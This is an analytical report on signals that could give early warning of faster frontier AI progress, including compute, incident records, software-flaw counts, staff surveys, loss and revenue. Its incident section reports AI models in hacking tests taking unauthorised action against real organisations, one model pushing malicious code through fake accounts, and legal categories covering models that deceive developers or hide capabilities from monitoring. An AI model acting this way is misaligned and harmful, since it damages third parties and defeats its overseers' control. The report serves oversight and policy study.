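The records include projections for individual sites one to three years ahead. Epoch AI's table has a December 2024 entry for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, when the site had no working chips, and projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. Such dates can slip, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. But Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would become the largest site in July, and its *AI data centers* listed Colossus 2 as the largest in November.

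A site's capacity sets a rough upper limit on the training run it can support. If Hyperion reached its projected size and Meta used all of it for three months at 40% of top speed, the run would use about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 46 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's records. The extra compute alone should add about 15 ECI points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the top score would rise by about 35 points between Grok 4's release in July 2025 and January 2028, so the extra compute would account for less than half of that rise.

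The same arithmetic shows that few developers can train the largest models. Over three months, a run as large as Grok 4's takes about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and a run of 10^28 FLOP takes 1.6 million. In Epoch AI's June table, no single site was due to have that many before late 2027, although a company could link several sites together. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

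Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI companies with the most resources together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They could therefore expand by renting existing chips, without constructing new buildings that satellites could photograph.

The limit also applies mainly to whoever reaches a capability first. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 3 × 10^24 in two years. A competitor who has seen what works can also avoid many failed experiments. Kimi K2.5, trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, matched Grok 4's ECI score six and a half months after Grok 4's release. That figure and R1's 3.5 × 10^24 are both below the EU's notification threshold of 10^25.

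## What incident records and software flaws reveal, and how late

Incident records begin only after an AI system has harmed someone, or nearly has, whereas compute records can concern models that don't exist yet. In 2026, even serious incidents took between one week and about eight months to become public. Counts of newly published software flaws are a quicker sign. They rose within weeks of the Claude Mythos Preview announcement, although companies had also begun spending much more on looking for flaws.

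### From an event to an entry

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database an article, court filing or other document about an event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes what the editor does next. She searches the existing entries, because a second article or a later lawsuit about the same event belongs under the original entry. If the event is new, she checks that it is specific, that an AI system was involved and helped cause it, that it did harm or nearly did, and that at least one source supports the essentials. Then she writes a title and a short description and records who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. One editor told the AI Incident Database that finding the developer and the first date of harm can take a lot of time.

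"Nearly did harm" has a narrow meaning. The event counts if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors also normally leave out forecasts, benchmark failures, errors that stay inside testing, and demonstrations of attacks that nobody has carried out. A model that suddenly became much better at hacking in tests would be at most an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur.

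Published figures for the typical delay between an event and its entry are hard to find. Each entry carries the date of the event, not the date it was added, so the counts for recent months are incomplete at first. Suppose 30 events happen every month, and editors enter half of them within a month and the rest over the following half-year. The latest month then shows 15 events. If the true number jumps to 45, the latest month shows about 22, which still looks like a fall from the 30 in older, complete months. An analyst can avoid this mistake by using saved copies of the database to compare each month's first count with other months' first counts.

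The OECD's monitor avoids most of this delay because software finds and sorts the news within days, but it also lets in much more, including forecasts and surveys. OECD's *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), logged in December 2025, covers a forecast of cyber threats by the credit-data company Experian and notes that the forecast describes no specific AI-caused incident. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) covers a survey by the security firm Bitdefender, in which 59.2% of respondents had experienced AI-driven social engineering (tricking people into giving access) in the past year. The monitor may have picked up the survey within days, but some of the attacks were up to a year old by the time respondents reported them.

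Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors would normally reject both items because the first is a forecast and the second is a total that nobody can break down into identifiable events.

### What a count of incidents measures

A count of incidents depends on at least three things:

entries = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of those events that reach the record

Better models could raise or lower the harm per use, since they make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage when misused. Suppose that in one year use doubles, harm per use falls by 30%, and journalists cover a 10% larger share of incidents. The number of database entries then rises by 54% (2 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.54), although each use has become safer. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* gives the growing number of systems and users as one reason reported incidents could increase dramatically.

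The actual monthly counts are also small enough for chance to matter. The database held more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and more than 1,200 fourteen months later. Editors therefore added about 32 a month. If incidents arrive independently, chance typically moves a monthly total of 32 by about six. A doubling would be obvious within a month, but a 20% rise would take about four months to stand out, even if editors entered every event on the day it happened. The analyst would still have to work out which of the three terms had changed.

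Press attention shifts between subjects, too. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some took a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. A burst of stories about fake videos would shrink the share for cyberattacks even if cyberattacks were as common as before. The monitor's method has also changed. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the procedure used before November 2024, so a chart that spans that date combines two ways of finding incidents.

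### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

Several incidents in 2026 have dates precise enough to measure the delay. On 9 July, OpenAI models that the company was testing began to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the models as its own on 21 July (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). The OECD's monitor, which processes events when they are one to four days old, could not have had an entry before about 17 July.

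The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar case later that month, when AI agents in a hacking test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the activity to 25–28 July and the discovery to 28 July. The institute made it public on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Analyses of the behaviour by AISI and Anthropic followed only in October, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two still disagreed about why newer models had behaved better.

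OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reports three cases in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. The search covered about 141,000 records but missed a further set. In August Anthropic found a fourth case there, from January, which it disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

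| Incident | Began | First public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 9 July | 16 July | 7 days, or 12 until OpenAI named its models |
| AISI's hacking test | 25 July | 4 August | 10 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | 9 September | 32 to 36 weeks |

AISI's case came out quickly because a security alarm went off while the test was still running. That was partly luck, since the alarm came from general monitoring of network traffic and nobody was watching the agents themselves. Anthropic found its cases only because it went back and looked. The table leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, so it probably omits the longest delays.

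Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude read these more closely. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but it isn't evidence about other developers' tests.

Companies also see much misuse that no public record contains. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The AI Incident Database was then adding roughly 400 incidents of all kinds a year, across all developers. A ban does not mean that harm occurred, and many of these users may have achieved nothing. Still, Anthropic would have seen a sudden improvement in what attackers could do with Claude long before an editor read about it in the news.

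The AISI case also shows that an incident total depends heavily on what is counted. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 test runs, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent. An editor could reasonably record these as one incident, while a tracker of harmful actions would add 19. Anthropic's four cases also share a cause, since all happened in tests built by the same partner and connected to the internet by mistake. Their number depends on that mistake at least as much as on what the models could do.

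The attack on Hugging Face mostly confirmed what people already had reason to believe about AI capabilities. Epoch AI (2026) points out that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. The incident did reveal that an unreleased OpenAI model, more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part, which the benchmark trackers had not shown. Outsiders learned of the model within two weeks of the attack, but they had no score showing how much more capable it was.

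### Software flaws as a faster trace

The founders of the AI Incident Database were partly inspired by the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme, which keeps a standard public list of software flaws. That list may reveal AI's hacking ability sooner than incident records do, because a flaw can be listed even if no one has been attacked. Epoch AI counts the flaws rated high or critical from 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. It excludes other sources because some submit many unreliable reports.

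Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Epoch AI found that the count was 142% above its 2025 baseline that month and 262% above it in May. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, roughly five times the highest monthly figure before the announcement.

Epoch AI published the April and May figures on 11 June, together with the hacking index that put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend. Anyone following the list could have seen the April rise in early May, about five weeks sooner. Once Epoch AI was watching, its *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) gave a figure for June on 2 July, two days after the month ended.

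That first June figure was about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the earlier record. Later corrections raised it to 1,550 but raised the old record from about 440 to 490, so the ratio fell to a little over three. Revisions of this size don't matter much when the count has tripled, but they could easily hide a real 10% rise or create a false one.

A more serious weakness is that organisations take time to publish the flaws they find. Anthropic says its Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to Mythos Preview, has identified more than 10,000 serious flaws. The 21 organisations published about 4,050 in June and July combined, including some unrelated to the project. The monthly count therefore lags well behind the discoveries.

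### Better models or more money

The rise may have come from more searching rather than better models. Anthropic offered Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI started a similar programme called Daybreak. If the organisations tripled their spending on the search, May's count of 3.6 times the baseline would mean that they found only a fifth more flaws per dollar than before. If they quadrupled it, they found slightly fewer per dollar. Their spending before April is not known.

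Some evidence suggests that older models could have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This is weak evidence, because recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. The modest findings in curl, which earlier AI tools had already searched thoroughly, are stronger evidence, but they come from a single program that people had checked unusually well.

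Glasswing's partners were more impressed. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. Neither comparison shows how an older model would have done with the same budget.

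The effects of money and ability are also hard to separate because a better model attracts more spending. Companies are more willing to pay for a search when the model raises fewer false alarms, since people have to check every alarm. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main improvements in this area of hacking were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. Those improvements would raise the number of published flaws even if the model were no better at spotting them. In its later analysis, Epoch AI considered it almost certain that some of the rise came from flaws becoming easier to find, but acknowledged that greater interest in the search had contributed.

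The flaw count gave early warning of an important change in software security, but it did not show how far ahead of trend the new model was. It also counts discovered flaws, whereas the clear jump in Mythos Preview's test scores was in turning known flaws into working attacks. A model that improved only at building attacks might not change the count at all.

### No rise in attacks on the public

If attackers had quickly gained the same abilities, ordinary people might have noticed. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in June and September 2026. The share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase after Claude Fable 5 came out in June.

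Unlike entries in an incident database, poll answers don't depend on whether a journalist wrote about the attack, but polls can miss small changes. Suppose each poll had asked 2,000 people and 10% had reported an incident in June. The September figure would have needed to reach about 12% before an analyst could be reasonably confident of a rise, so attacks could have grown by nearly a fifth without anyone detecting it. A poll of adults can also miss attacks on companies, and polling that began in June cannot show what changed in April or May.

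A large increase in harm to the public seems unlikely, but this is weak evidence against a jump in ability. The public got Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking, and only selected organisations got the Mythos models. Defenders were also fixing flaws at a record rate, which left attackers fewer to use. A tracker based on victim counts would have missed the jump in April and still shown nothing by September.

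### What legal deadlines would add

California's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's ordinary deadline will be 72 hours, 12 days shorter than California's. Getting a report 12 days sooner is useful when an AI agent is attacking hospitals. It would have made little difference in Anthropic's fourth case, because California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and Anthropic discovered that one about seven months after it happened.

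Only one category on California's list of critical incidents does not require anyone to have been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so a duty to report it would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and on what the test was for. A model score five months above trend would not by itself count as a critical incident.

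The public would not see the incident reports. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services only has to publish a yearly summary with identifying details removed. New York's reports also go to the state, where an office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law. Officials could therefore learn of a serious incident within days while public trackers had nothing to record for months.

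The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July, has a similar gap. Its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face when they introduced it. But the bill would require reports of only a few kinds of event, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model hiding its capabilities from monitoring, and only when they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so the bill would probably not have required a report of that attack.

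*AI Incident Collection*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends collecting small, frequent problems as well as rare, severe ones. The frequent ones are useful for early warning because a change in their rate can be detected sooner. If severe incidents happen once a year on average, chance alone will produce two or more in about a quarter of years, so a doubling of the rate could go unnoticed for a long time. A doubling would be clear within weeks for minor incidents that happen a hundred times a month.

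## Which earlier signals would help

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and most benchmark scores appear after a company has released a model. An earlier warning would have to come from changes that can be measured while the model is still in training, or while only the developer's staff can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI already measure several such things. A company's own test scores, published with the date staff got access to each model, would be the simplest of these signals and probably the most useful.

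### Four tests for a signal

A good early signal changes well before public scores do, is visible to outsiders, is hard for companies to manipulate, and rarely misleads. These requirements conflict, because the earliest signals, such as the amount of research done by AI, are also the least direct evidence of what a finished model can do.

An imperfect signal can still help. Suppose again that progress speeds up in 20% of periods, and that a signal catches 60% of the real accelerations and raises a false alarm in 10% of the steady periods. An alarm would then raise the probability of an acceleration from 20% to 60%. The detector from the ECI simulations would raise it only to 37%, because it gave so many false alarms. Nobody has published these rates for any of the signals below, and most have only a few public readings.

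### Internal scores with dates

Benchmark scores for internal models are the signal most similar to what trackers already publish. If companies disclosed these scores as soon as staff had access to a model, trackers would have had them six weeks before the announcement of Mythos Preview and up to seven months before the release of GPT-4. Companies would only have to disclose a date and a score for each model.

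The company could skew both numbers. It could report a later date by calling the first months of use a test, but the effect would be modest. At 14 ECI points a year, a date six weeks too late would understate its lead by 1.6 points, and a similar delay for every model would leave the slope unchanged. It could distort the results more through its choice of benchmarks. Internal scores are also no more precise than public ones, as the range of 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's analysis of Anthropic showed.

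Companies already use such evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's updated review, and the public could see neither. Later statements were more informative. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR published its estimate of roughly 2 times.

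### The share of research that AI does

If AI is speeding up research, the work inside AI companies should change before the resulting models exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The compute figures could also help determine how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from extra research compute. METR made a similar recommendation in its March 2025 advice on the US government's AI plans, which called for measuring how far the leading developers had automated their research.

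The share of work done by AI is hard to convert into a speed-up. If AI does a share s of a fixed set of tasks without using any human time, and people do the rest at their old speed, the team finishes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A share of 50% doubles the speed, 90% multiplies it by ten and 95% by twenty. Like a saturated benchmark, the measure shows large gains as small ones near the top, where a rise of five percentage points can double the speed.

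In practice the gain is much smaller, since people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses on its blog that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because much of the extra code has little value. A reader of the blog objects to the whole measure, arguing that AI changes which tasks a company takes on, so the old set of tasks no longer exists to compare with.

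Kwa, who works at METR, tried to get around this by estimating the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from the company's code output. Other METR staff disagree with his conclusion. One reader of his post considers a team that spends half its time coding and needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the team could only double its output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. If such a team's code output far more than doubles, either much of the code is surplus or code has begun to replace other kinds of work, and the output figure alone does not show which.

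Trends in the share may still be useful. Mowshowitz relays a projection by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI trends, based on Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. But "leading" research can be defined in different ways, and a company could choose a definition that makes it look cautious or impressive.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Staff surveys are inexpensive and can begin on the day employees get a model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviews the results available shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In February, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Opus 4.6 multiplied their productivity by a median of 2 and an arithmetic mean of 2.5. For Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was 4. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same responses, so the arithmetic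 mean rose by a factor of at least 1.6.

These surveys have serious faults. In its review of the February risk report, METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". METR wanted more respondents and finer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would show changes sooner.

In a later survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, whereas nobody had thought so of Opus 4.6. Even if Anthropic had picked the 18 at random, one "yes" would be compatible with anything from under 1% to 27% of all its researchers agreeing. Anthropic suspected that the optimistic answers would become less common after further discussion.

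People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. Todd cites METR's earlier finding that software engineers greatly overestimated the benefit. He adds that heavy users were probably more likely to answer Anthropic's survey. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true gain at about 1.6 times, not four. Wunan, a LessWrong user, cites a system card with the same median of two but a mean above three for power users. A few enthusiastic answers can easily cause that much difference between means.

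By November 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain, while METR measured progress at about twice its earlier pace. These numbers need not conflict, because only part of overall progress comes from better methods, and under Cotra's assumptions from the assessment of Anthropic, methods improve with the square root of researchers' work if compute for experiments grows no faster than before. The table applies this reasoning to each answer.

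| Gain in researchers' work | Overall pace if methods supplied half of earlier progress | If they supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times (February median) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times (Mythos Preview) | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times (November, informal) | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

METR's figure is an average over a year in which the reported gain grew severalfold, so the comparison is rough. Still, a twelvefold gain in work would not make models improve twelve times as fast.

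The change between staff surveys is more informative than any single result. If staff always report double the true figure, the exaggeration cancels when an analyst divides one survey's result by the previous one's. This works only if the company asks the same kinds of people the same questions each time. Staff may also know that a high answer could trigger restrictions under the company's safety policy, which gives them a reason to answer low.

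### Skill at choosing experiments

A test of research skill does not rely on self-reports. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, which separated the choice of experiments from the ability to write code. *TasteVal* compared each model with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, and efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

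This skill matters because a shortage of compute limits how much extra research labour can achieve. If a company gets 2.3 times as much from each experiment, this is like having 2.3 times as much research compute. In the model Tadepalli uses, that makes methods improve 2.3^0.45, or about 1.5, times as fast. The company's own researchers may be better than the recruited experts, which would make the benefit smaller.

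Extending the trend backwards from late September suggests that the best models matched the experts around early June. Such a crossing is easy to understand and could serve as a warning. But the trend begins only in December 2025, so it cannot show whether the skill is improving faster than it did before then. The test also has only eight tasks, and a company that trained its models on similar ones could raise the score without improving its research. For an unreleased model, the test would give an early warning only if the developer ran it or let someone else run it.

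### How well a model predicts text

A model's pretraining loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next in a text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct tokens, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

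A company knows a model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, so loss is available earlier than almost any test of the finished model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend since GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits, which a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

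Kaplan also argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 by further training V3, so the two models have the same pretraining loss, but R1 scored 6.7 ECI points higher. Tracking loss would have missed that jump, and probably much of the 2024 speed-up.

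The other two objections apply mainly to limits. A company has less reason to manipulate its loss figure if no rule depends on it, so loss could work better as a warning than as a rule. Outsiders would still need every company to measure loss on the same hidden text, because a model can get a low loss on text that resembles its training data. They would also need the figures promptly. METR found a sharp improvement around March 2026 in OpenAI's data, but OpenAI didn't publish those data until about eight months later.

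### Revenue and the price of computing

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers would not normally pay for a model that was good only at tests. Excluding Google's Gemini, the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026.

Growth in the companies' total revenue can speed up even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times. Suppose two companies start with revenues of 90 and 10 and grow at steady rates of 3.5 and 10 times a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total. A separate chart for each company would avoid this false alarm.

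Revenue is also a late signal, because customers start paying after a release and then need time to find uses for the model. Official statistics are even slower. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes a researcher who warns that these statistics describe what happened some months ago.

Chip rental prices change faster. They had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd found that they had risen by 30% in four months, which left them about 46% above the old trend. Todd reasons that chips become worth more when the AI running on them does more valuable work. He estimated that an Nvidia H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run around ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so prices had plenty of room to rise.

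Anyone can follow these prices, and no AI company controls them. But a chip shortage would raise them just as better models would. Todd himself wondered whether the rise was a blip caused by the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools, which were already public. A price rise is a reason to look for a jump, but it doesn't show which model, or even which company, is responsible.

### How the forecasters did

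Forecasters can combine many weak signals, but most forecasters work from public data. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares models with a predicted curve of task lengths. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and xAI's Grok 4 all reached their predicted lengths one to three months early. These errors are small but all in the same direction, so a reader could have learned to expect faster progress than the curve implied.

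Forecasts of the speed-up in research did worse. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, or two to four extra months of progress in a year. METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic, or almost eleven extra months. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, although Mowshowitz thinks statements from inside the companies had already made one likely.

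Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also revised their views sharply after METR's report. Before it, even the forecaster among them with the earliest estimate gave only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Teige (2026) points out in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* that their new date of 2027 assumes nobody deliberately slows development.

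These forecasts came after the evidence from inside Anthropic, so they could not have given early warning of it. Forecasters might do better if they had dated internal scores, but then the scores would be the early signal. A public forecast is most useful as a record of what people expected, because it makes a surprise easy to recognise when the data arrive.

### Building harder tests in advance

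Scores on a hard test do not change before a release, but having the test ready shortens the delay in measuring a new model afterwards, as the long search for a way to measure Mythos Preview showed. METR (2025) was already planning better ways to measure advancing capabilities in its November 2025 progress report, but its much longer tasks did not appear in an update until 20 November 2026.

Test builders need tasks far beyond what current models can do. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025. If a test takes a year to build and has to stay useful for another six months, time horizons will double five times over those 18 months, at 3.6 months per doubling. The longest tasks would then need to take people about 157 hours, or four working weeks. Understanding AI describes one of METR's older tasks, writing a faster version of a financial testing tool, which takes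 programmers about eight hours.

Such a test must also give partial credit, so that older models score above zero and provide a trend to compare with. The builder could save money by not timing people on every task, since ranking models against their predecessors does not require human times. Keeping the tasks private until they are needed to test models would make the test harder to game.

### What METR wants companies to disclose

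Most of the earliest signals exist only inside companies. METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* in June 2025, and its front page also lists a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR thinks developers should share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, even if they never release them. Where full publication would be too risky, developers could share the information with government bodies or outside researchers, or through trusted intermediaries.

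*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, divides biological safety test results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those a company should keep private. Under this scheme, companies share a result more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so is safe. That caution makes sense for details that could help someone build a weapon, but it would be excessive for a general test score, which contains no such details.

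METR acknowledges that disclosure could leak competitive information. This is a strong objection to disclosing training methods, and Anthropic gave the same reason for its redactions in November. It is a much weaker objection to disclosing a score and a date. A competitor would learn that a better model was possible, which might encourage it to hurry, but not how to build one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss curves, so the competitive harm from disclosing a trend seems tolerable, at least after some months.

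METR also warns that developers might avoid looking for risks if they had to disclose what they found. A developer could stop surveying staff or leave a dangerous skill untested. Requiring the same tests on a fixed schedule would reduce this problem, because a missing result would be visible. The problem is also smaller for measurements developers need anyway. They cannot sensibly train a large model without watching its loss, and they need benchmark scores to decide which methods work.

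### Confidential reports and auditors

Confidential reporting would answer much of the competitive objection. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the compute and training methods. Developers would also share evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive such reports only if it contributed its own.

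An official with this information could commission tests or warn hospitals before a release, and could compare companies, which no single developer can do. But she would need the technical skill to understand the reports, the security to protect them and the authority to act. Kolt and colleagues also list independence as a requirement, and accept that governments would need considerable time and skilled people to build these abilities.

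The public's detection delay would stay the same, because it ends only when someone makes a public statement. Under the 2024 scheme, a company's competitors could learn of a dangerous capability before the public did. Government silence would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that there had been no jump or that officials had decided not to mention one.

Auditors could publish a conclusion while keeping the evidence private, as METR largely did in November. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues for permanent access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose in development long before the final version that outsiders usually test. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own risk staff's, and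 to have them monitor its published measurements.

Auditors who are given access may still need a company's approval to publish what they find. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, for its first study of four companies METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR expects different terms in future.

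Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant and tell a careful auditor from a lenient one. Confidential auditing does not resolve disputes like the one over whether AI caused Anthropic's speed-up.

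### What would have moved before April 2026

If these signals had been public before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, an observer could have seen several of them move.

Anthropic's internal score would have been the clearest warning. Counting from the announcement, the company later put the model 5.8 points above its old trend, or about five months of progress. Staff had an early version from 24 February, and counting from that date, the lead is 7.4 points, or six and a half months. The true figure is probably in between, because staff also had earlier models before release, which would shift the whole trend line. The February version may have been weaker than the announced one, so the first score could have been lower.

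Harder tests could have supported Todd's estimate for Mythos Preview in March, when METR tested an early version. Todd estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours, compared with the 16 or 17 hours that steady progress would have produced, a difference of about five and a half months of progress. But Todd derived the estimate from Anthropic's internal index, so it isn't independent evidence, and METR's tasks at the time could not have confirmed it.

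| Signal | Movement before 7 April 2026 | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal score | 5 to 6½ months above trend, from 24 February if the early version was as strong | No |
| Share of Anthropic's research done by AI | No comparable figure for that spring | No |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Mean reported gain up from 2.5 times to at least 4, if Anthropic surveyed staff before the announcement | Only the February result |
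| Skill at choosing experiments | More than doubled since December, if the later trend was steady | No, the test did not exist |
| OpenAI's text prediction | Sharp improvement around March | No |
| Combined revenue | About 14% above the 2025 growth path by the end of March | Partly |
| Chip rental prices | Up to 46% above the old trend over four months, most of them before the announcement | Yes |
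| Expert forecasts | No clear warning; Greenblatt expected a research speed-up of at most 1.3 times in 2026 | Yes |
| Harder tests | Possibly 5½ months above trend in March | No, METR lacked enough long tasks |

Revenue moved less than the growth rates suggest. Growing eightfold a year instead of 4.7-fold makes revenue only 14% higher after three months, and one large contract could account for much of that. Revenue could not have been a sign of Mythos Preview itself, because customers did not have the model, and neither could text prediction at OpenAI, because OpenAI did not make it. At most, they could have suggested that AI in general was advancing faster.

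Six weeks before the announcement, and 15 weeks before Epoch AI confirmed the jump in hacking ability, an observer with all these signals could have reported that Anthropic had an unusually strong model. To know whether Anthropic's pace had changed permanently, she would also have needed the scores of later internal models, so a single early disclosure would have been much less useful than regular disclosures.

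### The signals compared

The ratings below are judgments, since none of these signals has a long record as a warning of jumps.

| Signal | Lead over public scores | Can outsiders see it? | Ease of gaming | Risk of misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal scores dated by staff access | Weeks to months | Only if the company agrees | Moderate, through the choice of tests | Moderate, with errors similar to those of public scores |
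| Share of research done by AI | Possibly months | Anthropic has published a snapshot | Easy, through the definition of work | High, because extra work may have little value |
| Staff surveys | Weeks to months | Summaries only | Easy | High for the level, lower for changes between identical surveys |
| Skill at choosing experiments | Possibly months, if developers test internal models | Yes for public models | Moderate, if companies train on similar tasks | Unknown, with only eight tasks |
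| Text prediction | Weeks to months | Two companies' curves, published late | Easy without a shared hidden text | High when gains come from reinforcement learning |
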